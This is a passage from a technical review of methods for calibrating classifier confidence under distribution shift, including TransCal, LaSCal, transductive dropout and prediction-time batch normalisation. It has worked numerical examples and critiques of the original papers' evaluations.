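Moreo (2025) partly answered the fourth reviewer's question in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, which compared TransCal, Park and colleagues' method and two later methods with Platt scaling fitted on the source alone. Three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) classified reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp as positive or negative, with each site serving in turn as source and as target. For each of the 18 combinations of model, source and target, Moreo drew 100 test sets of 250 reviews, ranging from all source to all target.

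None of the four methods beat Platt scaling overall, though TransCal had the best average rank among them. The methods did better where the shift appeared larger. When the source was Yelp reviews of businesses and the target was film reviews, TransCal and the method of Park and colleagues both beat Platt scaling with all three language models.

Moreo's test put the weighting methods at somewhat of a disadvantage. Half of the test sets contained mostly source reviews, for which ordinary calibration works well, and 250 reviews is a small sample for estimating a density ratio. TransCal was also designed for networks trained by domain adaptation, and the tested networks were not trained that way. But small samples and shifts of unknown size are common in practice, and users can't count on weighting to beat a simple correction in those conditions.

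### Later methods

Later work still estimates the target's calibration error from labelled source data, but changes the assumption or the quantity to estimate. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, assume label shift, so each class needs only one weight, its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. Suppose that half of a clinic's 1,000 patients are ill, and the classifier gives 100 of them a probability of illness of 0.8, correctly for 80. In a screening programme, 100 of 1,000 people are ill, so the weight for illness is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If 52 people there get a probability of 0.8, LaSCal estimates that 0.2 × 80 = 16 of them are ill, or 31%, and finds the temperature that minimises such gaps over all classes. On artificially unbalanced versions of CIFAR-100, it reduced the calibration error, summed over classes, to 5.9, compared with 28.5 for temperature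 scaling, 25.1 for the method of Park and colleagues and 56.4 for TransCal. There is reason to be wary of this result, because Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that LaSCal's temperatures were unusually high. A very high temperature gives each of the hundred classes a probability near 1%, which is its true frequency in the balanced target set, so almost uninformative predictions would score well. On three other data sets, LaSCal was close to the best method but did not beat it. It also needs a few thousand examples for a reliable estimate, and its weights may be unreliable for rare classes. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) uses no density ratios. It adjusts the accuracy measured on the source to estimate accuracy on the target, then fits the confidence to that estimate, and reports a clear improvement over importance weighting on several standard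 data sets. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, apply class weights to a stream of unlabelled inputs, with a separate calibrated classifier used only to estimate the current class proportions.

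## 2020: training a network to be less certain on the target set

Importance weighting uses the target inputs mainly after training, to choose one temperature for all inputs. In the same year, *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Chan, Alaa and colleagues, 2020) used target inputs during training. It introduced transductive dropout, which trains a network so that its predictions vary more on inputs that are common in the target and rare in the source. The method builds on Bayesian neural networks, and it needs unlabelled data because of how people approximate these networks.

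### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training finds one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over sets of weights instead. It starts from a prior, which gives the plausibility of each set before any data, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the labelled examples. The prediction for a new input x is an average over the posterior (strictly an integral, since weights are continuous):

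P(y | x, data) = Σ P(y | x, weights) × P(weights | data)

Some uncertainty would remain even if we knew the right weights, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. The rest is model uncertainty, which arises when plausible sets of weights give different predictions for x, usually because there are few labelled examples like it. Covariate shift does not change P(y | x), so Chan and colleagues concentrated on model uncertainty.

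Suppose the source data contains only red balls and blue cubes. A network could tell them apart by shape or by colour, and both rules fit perfectly. For a blue ball, one rule gives "ball" and the other "cube", so if the prior favours neither, averaging over the posterior gives each label 50%. A thousand unlabelled blue balls would not change this, because neither rule implies anything about how common blue balls are. In general, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of P(y | x, weights) over the labelled examples. An unlabelled input contributes only a factor for how common it is, which doesn't depend on the weights and so cancels when the posterior is normalised.

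Zhou and Levine (2021) point out in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* that unlabelled inputs are informative only if one adds an assumption linking them to the labels. They assumed that most target inputs have one unambiguous label, which favours weights that classify the target inputs confidently. Chan and colleagues did nearly the opposite with the same kind of data.

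Computing the exact average is feasible only for tiny networks. An approximation may cover only weights close to one solution, such as the colour rule, and the network will then be overconfident about blue balls. In this case unlabelled blue balls do help, because we can use them to find where the approximation needs more spread.

Chan and colleagues state that a true Bayesian model "with appropriate priors" would capture the model uncertainty on the target from the labelled source alone. This condition is hard to meet. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used a very slow sampling method to approximate the posterior of neural networks far more accurately than usual. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, such a network was over five percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained one, but on the most heavily pixelated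 pictures it was only 44% accurate, against 69%. They traced the problem to weights that the training data don't determine. For instance, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect a training prediction and remain as random under the posterior as under the prior. If noise then brightens the corners, those random weights disturb the prediction. Conventional training shrinks these weights towards zero, so the noise has less effect.

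### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was designed to prevent overfitting by setting a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed that it also amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Each random pattern of dropped units is a draw from a distribution over weights, and training brings that distribution closer to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of unknown functions.

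This justifies Monte Carlo dropout, the method of averaging many runs, which did well on photographs in the 2019 benchmark. It also means the variance of those runs can be used as a measure of model uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no change.

Suppose four runs give one patient a risk of death of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and another patient 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45. The mean is 0.25 for both, but the standard deviation is 0.05 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so the spread contains information that the mean lacks. A method can therefore change the spread without changing the mean, and ECE depends on the mean because confidence does.

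Transductive dropout requires the spread of predictions to grow as inputs get further from the labelled examples, which the training objective of Monte Carlo dropout does not require.

### Transductive dropout

Chan and colleagues reasoned that an input's presence in the target set is itself a sign that the network should be less certain about it. They gave every source input the pseudo-label 0 and every target input the pseudo-label 1, and trained the network so that its own variance predicts the pseudo-label. The variance therefore distinguishes source inputs from target inputs, as the domain discriminator does in importance weighting.

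During training, each input passes through the network several times with dropout on. The variance v of the outputs is converted into a number between 0 and 1 by

g(v) = v ÷ (1 + v),

which serves as the estimated probability that the input comes from the target. A variance of 0 gives 0, a variance of 1 gives 0.5, and a variance of 9 gives 0.9. The regulariser, a term added to the training loss, is the usual loss for a two-class prediction:

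regulariser = − Σ over source inputs of log(1 − g(v)) − Σ over target inputs of log g(v)

The regulariser is small when variance is low on the source and high on the target. The published formula lacks the minus signs, evidently by mistake, since minimising it as printed would favour low variance on the target. The rest of the loss is the squared error on the labelled source examples, and an optional factor weights the regulariser.

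With one dropout rate for all inputs, the network can vary the spread of its predictions only slightly from one input to the next. Chan and colleagues therefore added a second network that computes a dropout rate from the input. The two networks train together, and the second learns to assign different rates where unlabelled points are dense and labelled points are rare.

They illustrated the method on a curve-fitting problem with 50 labelled source points and 50 unlabelled target points. The inputs were normally distributed with variance 4, with a mean of 7 for the source and 11 for the target, and the labels had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Monte Carlo dropout remained confident as the inputs moved away from the source. Transductive dropout gave similar predictions near the labelled points but much wider intervals over the target. Its learned dropout rates were all close to 0.18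 on the source and varied far more on the target.

### How much variance the regulariser calls for

Chan and colleagues do not work out how large the variance should become, but the calculation is short if one takes the regulariser alone and lets the variance have any value at each input. With n labelled source points and m unlabelled target points, the numbers expected near x are proportional to n × p(x) and m × q(x), where p and q are the source and target densities. Since 1 − g(v) = 1 ÷ (1 + v), these points contribute

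n p(x) × log(1 + v) + m q(x) × log[(1 + v) ÷ v].

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

[n p(x) + m q(x)] ÷ (1 + v) = m q(x) ÷ v, so v = (m ÷ n) × q(x) ÷ p(x).

The best variance is the density ratio multiplied by m ÷ n. It is higher where target inputs are relatively more common, as intended, but its size is hard to justify. Collecting ten times as many unlabelled inputs makes it ten times as large, although the exact posterior would not change. Making both data sets a hundred times larger leaves it unchanged, although the extra labels ought to reduce model uncertainty. The variance doesn't depend on label noise either. Replacing the two sums with averages would remove the dependence on m ÷ n, as would training on batches with equal numbers of source and target inputs.

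In the curve-fitting problem, m ÷ n is 1 and the density ratio works out at e^(x − 9). The regulariser's preferred standard deviation is the square root of that:

| Input x | Position | Preferred variance | Preferred standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two standard deviations below the source mean | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Source mean | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 9 | Halfway between the means | 1.0 | 1.0 |
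| 11 | Target mean | 7.4 | 2.7 |

At the target mean, a 95% interval would be more than 10 units wide, although the true curve rises by only about 0.9 between x = 7 and x = 11. With 500 unlabelled points instead of 50, the standard deviation there would be 8.6. At x = 3, where labelled points are scarce, the preferred spread is smaller than at the source mean because target points are even scarcer. The regulariser raises uncertainty where the unlabelled points are, so it offers no protection if later inputs fall elsewhere.

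A trained network won't necessarily reach these values, because dropout can't produce an arbitrary spread at every input and the same weights also have to fit the labels. How much fitting the labels limits the spread depends on whether the loss scores the mean over runs or each run separately. The formula in the paper uses the mean, which doesn't directly penalise spread. Scoring each run, which is the usual practice, would penalise spread on labelled inputs.

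### The prostate cancer study

The main experiment simulated a hospital system that has patient records but no outcomes to train on. Chan and colleagues trained networks to predict death among 240,486 American prostate cancer patients and applied them to 10,086 British ones. The inputs were age, clinical stage, treatment, Gleason score (a grade given to the tumour) and PSA level (a protein in the blood that indicates the disease). The British patients were generally older and had higher Gleason scores, but were at earlier clinical stages. Treating the difference between the two groups as covariate shift means assuming that an American and a British patient with the same record have the same risk of death. Differences in care could easily make this assumption false.

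All the networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. The baselines were an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of 0.5, concrete dropout (which learns a dropout rate during training), an ensemble of ten networks, a simplified version of MixMatch (a method for learning from labelled and unlabelled data together), and dropout in the last layer only. Another baseline kept the input-dependent dropout rates but removed the regulariser. The team chose each method's settings using a held-out tenth of the labelled patients, selected to resemble the British ones.

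The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For mortality, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. For error prediction, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction had a larger spread than a randomly chosen right one. In both cases, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

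| Method | Mortality AUROC | Error-prediction AUROC | Average width of 95% interval | Standard deviation on misclassified patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.720 | – | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.151 | 0.066 |
| Ensemble | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| MixMatch | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
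| Transductive dropout, no regulariser | 0.836 | 0.808 | 0.197 | 0.068 |
| Transductive dropout | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.130 | 0.110 |

Transductive dropout had the best AUROC on both tasks. It beat concrete dropout, the best standard baseline, by 0.070 for mortality and 0.063 for error prediction, several times the reported margins of error (about 0.01). Results without the regulariser show that input-dependent dropout rates contributed 0.045 of the gain for mortality and the regulariser 0.025. For error prediction, the regulariser contributed 0.049 of the gain.

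The method had the largest standard deviation of all on misclassified patients, but its intervals were narrower on average than those of concrete dropout, so it did not widen every interval.

The narrowing is still strange, because the regulariser should have increased the spread on British patients, and the paper does not explain the decrease. If training used all the patients, m ÷ n was 0.042, and the regulariser alone would push the standard deviation to about 0.20 where British and American patients are equally common. The average interval widths correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.05 without the regulariser and 0.03 with it. Also, because a predicted risk lies between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed 0.25 and g(v) can't exceed 0.2, so the network could never rate a patient as more likely British than American.

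Chan and colleagues also estimated the effect on treatment. They assumed that doctors treat patients whose risk is above 15%, and that an expert correctly reclassifies any patient whose 95% interval reaches that threshold. Under these assumptions, transductive dropout would have led to treatment for 189 additional patients whom the network had wrongly classified as low-risk, compared with 76 for concrete dropout and 8 for Monte Carlo dropout. These counts exclude the low-risk patients whom the expert would have reviewed unnecessarily.

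### Ranking errors is different from calibration

Despite the paper's title, none of its measures tests calibration in the sense of agreement between confidence and accuracy. It doesn't report ECE, and error-prediction AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so dividing every standard deviation by ten would leave it unchanged. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) treats AUROC as a measure of ranking and uses ECE for calibration. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulated two models whose confidences differed only by a shift, and both had exactly the same AUROC for detecting misclassifications.

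Ranking cases by uncertainty is useful in itself, since a hospital with time to review a hundred cases wants the hundred most doubtful ones. But the scores are hard to compare across methods. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that such comparisons are invalid, because each model makes different errors and is therefore scored on a different detection problem. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), a method can also get a higher error-prediction AUROC just because it is more accurate. The paper therefore adds a score that compares a method's ranking with the best possible ranking for the same number of errors.

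The prostate results may be a case of this. For four of the seven methods with both scores, including transductive dropout, the AUROCs for predicting mortality and predicting errors differ by 0.004 or less. The error-prediction scores would largely repeat the mortality scores if a network predicted survival for nearly every patient and its spread grew with the predicted risk. The misclassified patients would then be the ones who died, and ranking patients by spread would be the same as ranking them by risk. The data on the misclassified patients fit this explanation. Their average age was 74, against 70 for all the British patients and 66 for the Americans, and their average PSA level was 28.6, against 18.4 and 14.8. Chan and colleagues took these figures as evidence that the networks fail on patients who are rare in the source, but old patients with high PSA levels are also the most likely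 to die. The paper doesn't report how many deaths each method predicted, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

### Smaller data sets and later work

An appendix gives results on three small public data sets (Breast Cancer, Iris and Wine), which Chan and colleagues turned into two-class problems and split so that the test examples differed from the training ones. Transductive dropout had the highest error-prediction AUROC on each, with 0.975, 0.877 and 0.951. On Breast Cancer the next best was the version without the regulariser, with 0.945. Its leads over concrete dropout on Iris (0.847) and the ensemble on Wine (0.939) are smaller than the margins of error. Only 30 of the 150 Iris flowers were in the test set, so the score depends on a few errors. The Breast Cancer figures for concrete dropout, 0.791 and 0.794, are the same as in the prostate study and are probably a copying error. Transductive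 dropout did not reduce accuracy much, though four other methods had a higher classification AUROC on Breast Cancer than its 0.968.

Independent tests of transductive dropout are hard to find. Zhou and Levine describe it but leave it out of their experiments because it needs the source and target data at the same time. Later researchers have still trained Bayesian networks to be uncertain on particular inputs, but with different data. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) tried four ways of adding inputs from outside the training distribution to Bayesian training, and found that the resulting networks were competitive with recent non-Bayesian methods.

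Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the prior depend on the input to be predicted, so that the posterior, unlike the standard one, changes when an unusual input arrives. They train without a target set by drawing many small random samples from the source, which differ from the whole by chance, and treating them as simulated shifts. With enough samples, at least one is likely to resemble the real target if the target lies within the support of the source. Their method had the lowest calibration error on an artificial problem with a gap in the training data. It also had the highest accuracy in six tests on corrupted pictures and photographs of faces, for which the paper doesn't report calibration. In those six tests, a tenth of each training set came from the condition that dominated the test set, so the shift was not entirely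 new to the network.

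## 2020 to 2021: what it means to need the target data in advance

Fitting any of the 2020 methods requires first collecting inputs from the target, and two of the four teams acknowledged this limitation. Park and colleagues left for future work the case where a classifier sees new examples one after another. Chan and colleagues wrote that transductive dropout seems unsuited to online deployment, where new inputs keep arriving, because it trains on the target data. They considered it closer to transductive learning, which aims only to label one given set of points, than to methods that learn a rule for all future inputs.

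They replied that users need to retrain the network only when a significant amount of new data arrives that has shifted even further than the original target, not for every new prediction.

This is correct but incomplete. Once trained, the network computes a dropout rate and a prediction for any input, including inputs outside the target set. But someone has to notice that the new data have shifted, and the paper proposes no way to do so. One option is to train a discriminator to distinguish the inputs used for fitting from recent ones, and to refit if it does better than chance, although it may react to harmless changes. The condition that the data must have shifted further is also too narrow, because inputs can move in a new direction or back towards the source, and the old fit may be wrong in either case.

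### Missing source data and missing target data

In 2021 two papers objected to the data requirements of these methods. Zhou and Levine observed that developers often can't anticipate a shift while training a network, so the network has to adapt after deployment, when the training data may no longer be accessible. Importance weighting is impossible in that situation, because estimating the density ratio requires either the training inputs or a generative model, which is a model that has learned how those inputs are distributed. The same objection applies to transductive dropout.

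For the weighting methods, getting permission to share the source data is a bigger problem than storing it. If the network stays fixed, fitting the discriminator and the temperature requires only the features, logits and label of each source example. At four bytes per number, the features for ten thousand examples with 2,048 features each take up about 82 megabytes, which is easy to ship with a classifier. But a hospital that isn't allowed to share its patients' X-rays might not be allowed to share features computed from them either. Transductive dropout needs the original inputs because it trains the whole network.

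In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the target data may not exist yet when developers calibrate the classifier. Their examples are new kinds of sensor, and cars that drive in extreme weather or over unexplored terrain. Park and colleagues had motivated their work with a robot exploring a new environment, but such a robot has no pictures of a place it hasn't visited. Gong and colleagues also objected that methods that need target data in advance depend heavily on how far apart the source and target are, and that one fixed source and one fixed target leave little room to bring them closer.

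Their method uses no target data, but it needs labelled examples from several related settings, a requirement they consider more realistic for applications like these. They also noted that anyone who has target inputs at the calibration stage can use them to estimate the density ratio.

### What each method needs, and when

The table lists each method's requirements. "Weighting alone" and "weighting and learned features" are the two versions that Park and colleagues tested. Weighted Platt scaling is the more successful of the two corrections that Pampari and Ermon tried. CDAN is an unsupervised domain adaptation method.

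| Method | Parts fitted with source labels | Parts fitted with source and target inputs together | When the target inputs must be ready | Parts to refit if the target moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | Network, temperature | Discriminator | Before calibration | Discriminator and its own temperature, classifier's temperature |
| Weighting and learned features | Network, added layers, temperature | Added feature layer, discriminator | Before calibration | Added layers, discriminator, both temperatures |
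| Weighted Platt scaling | Network, Platt parameters | Discriminator, and the network if CDAN trains it | Before calibration, or before training with CDAN | Discriminator, Platt parameters, and the network with CDAN |
| TransCal | Network, exponent, temperature | Network, discriminator | Before training | Network, discriminator, exponent, temperature |
| Transductive dropout | Main network | Main network, network that sets the dropout rates | Before training | Both networks |

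Each of these methods still needs the source labels when the target distribution changes. With TransCal, a user could save time by keeping the old network and refitting only the discriminator, the exponent and the temperature. The post-hoc calibration would be valid, but the network would still be adapted to the old target.

Fitting the temperature takes very little time, but the rest of the method can take hours. Park and colleagues report the calibration overhead and the total running time for each transfer, but the labels seem to be swapped, because the overhead is always larger than the total. The longer time ranges from 1.2 hours (MNIST to SVHN) to 5.2 hours (webcam to Amazon pictures), even though the networks have only one hidden layer. A refit that takes hours is easy to schedule once a month, but it can't keep up with a camera that moves from daylight into a tunnel.

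A refit also needs enough source and target data. Pampari and Ermon varied the number of source examples used to fit the temperature and found that, with very few, the weighted fit could do worse than the unweighted one. New target inputs also take time to accumulate, and the classifier keeps using the old correction until there are enough.

### The example with a moving target

In the example of easy and hard pictures, the classifier is right on 90% of easy pictures and 50% of hard ones, and gives them all the same confidence. Easy pictures made up 80% of the source but 20% of the target, and the weighted fit correctly lowered the confidence to 0.58. Suppose the classifier now runs on a stream in which the share of easy pictures, e, can change. Its accuracy is

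0.9 × e + 0.5 × (1 − e) = 0.5 + 0.4 × e,

which equals 0.58 only when e is 0.2. Every change of ten percentage points in the share of easy pictures moves the accuracy by four points, while the confidence stays where it is.

| Share of easy pictures | Accuracy | Error of the weighted fit (0.58) | Error of the source fit (0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.08 too high | 0.32 too high |
| 20% | 0.58 | none | 0.24 too high |
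| 50% | 0.70 | 0.12 too low | 0.12 too high |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.24 too low | none |

At an even mixture, the weighted fit is no better calibrated than ordinary temperature scaling on the source, which used no target data. If the stream becomes easier still, the weighted fit is worse. Underconfidence sends too many pictures to a human and overconfidence lets mistakes through, but both mislead a user who relies on the probabilities.

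Refitting solves the problem if the new mixture is stable. With half the pictures easy, the weights become 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and the weighted accuracy on the source is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, which is correct for the new mixture. Even if a discriminator sorts the pictures perfectly, the share of easy ones estimated from a hundred new pictures has a standard error of 0.05, which adds a standard error of 0.02 to the confidence. If the stream changed from 20% easy to 50% halfway through the collection, the collection would be 35% easy. The fitted confidence would be 0.64, still 0.06 too low for the pictures now arriving.

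Transductive dropout, by contrast, gives each input its own uncertainty. A classifier that gave easy pictures a confidence of 0.9 and hard ones 0.5 would stay calibrated under any mixture of the two without a refit, but transductive dropout isn't designed to produce those values. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, its regulariser taken alone favours a variance equal to the density ratio, which is 0.25 for easy pictures and 4 for hard ones under the original target. Under the even mixture, these become 0.625 and 2.5. The favoured variance on easy pictures is then two and a half times as high, although the classifier is still right on 90% of them.

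### Inputs that the source does not contain

Now suppose that a fifth of the stream is night photographs, which the source lacks, and that the rest keeps the original proportions of easy and hard pictures. The daytime pictures contribute 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.464 to the overall accuracy. The night photographs contribute between 0 and 0.2, depending on how many the classifier gets right. The overall accuracy therefore lies between 0.464 and 0.664, and weighting can't narrow this range.

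The average weight can show that part of the target is missing from the source. Easy pictures are now 16% of the target and hard ones 64%, so the true weights are 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2 and 0.64 ÷ 0.2 = 3.2. Their average over the source is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.8. It would be 1 if the source covered the whole target, and the shortfall of 0.2 is the share of night photographs, which the source lacks. But Pampari and Ermon normalised their weights, a common step that makes them add up to a fixed total. Here it would turn 0.2 and 3.2 back into 0.25 and 4, and the fit would give 0.58 again, as if there were no night photographs. Estimated weights are also noisy, so an average of 0.8 could come from a poor discriminator instead.

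Computing the ratio on features can make the weights finite, but the fit then assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on night photographs and on daytime photographs with the same features.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Two target datasets can have the same unlabelled inputs but different labels, even when the source data are identical. Suppose the classifier is right on every night photograph in the first dataset, where its overall accuracy is 0.664, and wrong on all of them in the second, where its accuracy is 0.464. A calibration method receives the same data in both cases, so it must give the same confidences. Its average confidence will therefore be off by at least 0.10, half the difference between the two accuracies, in at least one case. A better algorithm or more unlabelled photographs would not lower this minimum error.

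If the covariate shift assumption is false, the worlds can also differ on inputs that the source contains. Suppose the classifier is right on 50% of hard pictures in one target and on 30% in another, because the correct labels have changed. The accuracy is 0.58 in the first case and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 in the second, although the inputs are again the same. Importance weighting avoids this second ambiguity only by assuming covariate shift.

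Two theoretical papers make the point general. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied algorithms that learn a classifier from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They considered three assumptions:

1. The source and target inputs have similar distributions, as measured by the kind of classifier the algorithm can choose.
2. Some single classifier of that kind has a low error on both the source and the target.
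3. Covariate shift holds.

They proved that if either the first or the second assumption is dropped, the remaining two can't guarantee successful learning for any algorithm without target labels. They also showed that reweighting is unreliable in general, because it can greatly improve the learned classifier on one task and greatly harm it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the data the algorithm receives. This doesn't contradict the identity behind importance weighting, because covariate shift alone doesn't ensure that the source covers the target.

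These theorems concern learning an accurate classifier, whereas calibration keeps the predicted classes and only estimates how often they are right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) contains a result closer to this problem. The result assumes that the full distribution of labelled source data and the full distribution of target inputs are known, so sample size plays no part. With no assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the target can be determined if and only if those two distributions determine the probability of each label given the input on the target.

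Anyone who knows the label probabilities can calculate the accuracy. For the converse, suppose two different sets of label probabilities both fit the data. They must disagree about some group of inputs, so a classifier that predicts the label they disagree about has a different accuracy under each set. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

The result also applies to calibration, because a calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. If a method could calibrate any classifier under any shift, averaging the confidences would give the classifier's accuracy, and Garg and colleagues showed that no method can estimate accuracy under every shift.

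Garg and colleagues still considered accuracy worth estimating. Under covariate shift, each input has the same label probabilities on the target as on the source, so the target accuracy is determined if the source covers the target. They also proposed a practical method that often works outside these conditions. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It fails completely on the easy and hard pictures, because they all have the same confidence and a threshold can't separate them. Impossibility results concern the worst case and don't establish how often real shifts resemble it. Checking whether a particular shift does requires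 target labels.

### Scoring a method on the points used to fit it

Researchers have target labels for their benchmarks, so they can check the corrected confidences. Checking them on the same target inputs used to fit the correction is a narrower test than checking them on new target inputs. The four papers differ in how clearly they distinguish these two checks.

- **TransCal.** The algorithm that Wang and colleagues published has a single target set. It trains the network and the discriminator on that set, and then calibrates the predictions for it.
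- **Transductive dropout.** Chan and colleagues describe one group of British patients and no others held back for scoring. This implies that the network was trained on the patients it was then scored on, though the paper doesn't state it.
- **Park and colleagues.** They split each data set into training, validation and test examples and calculated the ECE on test data, but they don't specify which part of the target trained the discriminator.
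- **Pampari and Ermon.** Where a data set had no standard split, they scored the methods on 70% of the target and used the other 30% to fit the oracle calibration. The main text doesn't specify which part trained the discriminator.

It is fair to fit and evaluate a correction on the same target points, since none of the methods sees the target labels. This is also the right evaluation for transductive learning, where the task is to classify one closed collection of records. But it doesn't test whether the correction works equally well on new inputs from the same target, as a hospital would need it to.

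For weighted temperature scaling, the difference is probably small, because the target inputs affect the result only through the discriminator and a single temperature can't be tuned to individual pictures. Transductive dropout is more of a concern because it trains the network to have high variance on the particular inputs in the target set. A flexible network could learn to recognise those inputs and remain too certain about new ones. This is unlikely to have much effect with ten thousand patients described by a handful of variables, but it is a greater risk on small public data sets such as Iris, whose target set has 30 flowers. Fitting on one half of the target set and scoring on the other would show whether calibration is worse on new inputs, without requiring more data.

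A harder test would be to fit a correction on one target and score it on another, as in the moving-target example, but none of the four papers reports one. In the closest experiment, Pampari and Ermon fixed the ratio of two CIFAR-10 classes at 8 to 1 in the source and moved the target ratio further and further from it. The gap between ordinary temperature scaling and oracle calibration grew with the shift, while weighted calibration did as well as the oracle throughout. But the weights were exact and matched each new target, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an old correction goes out of date.

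### When it is reasonable to expect the data

For some uses, the target data exist long before the first prediction. A hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere usually has years of its own X-rays on file. Park and colleagues give two hospitals with different patient populations as an example of covariate shift, and Chan and colleagues describe a country where privacy rules make patients' outcomes unavailable but their other records can be used. In both cases the shift is a single, known change from one population to another, so the developers can plan for it. The requirement also poses no problem for a closed archive, such as a library of old photographs that a museum wants to label once.

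Existing records still have to resemble those of future patients. Images from before the hospital replaced its scanner may not represent those taken afterwards, and a collection made in winter may contain too many chest infections. A hospital that starts a screening programme will see healthier people than those in its files.

Old records often include diagnoses, in which case a method for unlabelled data may be unnecessary. In the example, labelling a hundred target pictures would give an estimate of the accuracy, 0.58, with a standard error of about 0.05, and labelling four hundred would halve that standard error. Ordinary temperature scaling on the source was off by 0.24, so even a small labelled sample would remove most of the error, without assuming covariate shift or needing the source data. The 2020 methods are most useful where inputs are plentiful but labels are unavailable or slow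 to arrive, as with deaths from prostate cancer, which may occur many years after diagnosis.

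## 2020 to 2021: adapting to each unlabelled batch at prediction time

A hospital with no archive of images from its new scanner can't use importance weighting or transductive dropout, but it will have unlabelled images from that scanner on the day it needs its first predictions. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, observed that large systems already group their inputs into batches, because graphics processors handle hundreds at once more efficiently than one at a time. Such a system therefore holds an unlabelled sample of the current distribution for a few milliseconds before it predicts. That is enough time to recompute some averages inside the network, but not to retrain it.

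### Batch normalisation with the test batch's own statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network on a common scale. Each layer has many channels, and a channel measures one feature, such as an edge in a certain direction, at every position in the picture. For each channel, the layer computes

normalised value = (value − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε),

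where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β, both learned in training. While the network trains, μ and σ² come from the current batch, over all its pictures and positions. For prediction, standard practice is to use running averages saved from training, so that the prediction for one picture doesn't depend on which others arrive with it.

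Prediction-time batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the test batch instead of those saved from training. Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, so a value of 6 was normalised to (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 1. If fog adds 6 to every value in the channel, the 6 becomes 12, and the saved statistics normalise it to (12 − 4) ÷ 2 = 4, which later layers may never have received in training. The foggy batch has a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation, so its own statistics normalise the 12 to (12 − 10) ÷ 2 = 1.

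The change takes one line of code and works well on artificial corruptions. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, developed the same idea at the same time. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted ImageNet pictures also used in the 2019 benchmark, they raised the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet from 39.2% to 50.7%, and all 25 networks they tested from a standard library improved. Nado and colleagues found gains on the corrupted photographs and on the Criteo advertising data. Zhou and Levine later found that, at the strongest level of corruption, the change reduced ECE from 0.249 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.388 to 0.238 on CIFAR-100.

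Calibration improves partly because accuracy does, but confidence also changes. On ImageNet-C, Nado and colleagues found that using batch statistics instead of the saved averages slightly lowered confidence, and that predictions made with the same confidence were more often correct. They compare the division by σ to temperature scaling with a temperature that adapts to each batch without labels. However, the procedure does not optimize calibration, so it may overcorrect.

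A batch of about a hundred pictures gave nearly the full benefit on CIFAR-10. Nado and colleagues also tried computing the statistics on the first batch of each corrupted set and reusing them for the rest, and performance dropped only slightly. A hospital could therefore take the statistics from its first few hundred images and keep them for as long as the scanner stays the same. Batches containing as many as 19 kinds of corruption gave a smaller benefit, but still did better than the averages saved from training.

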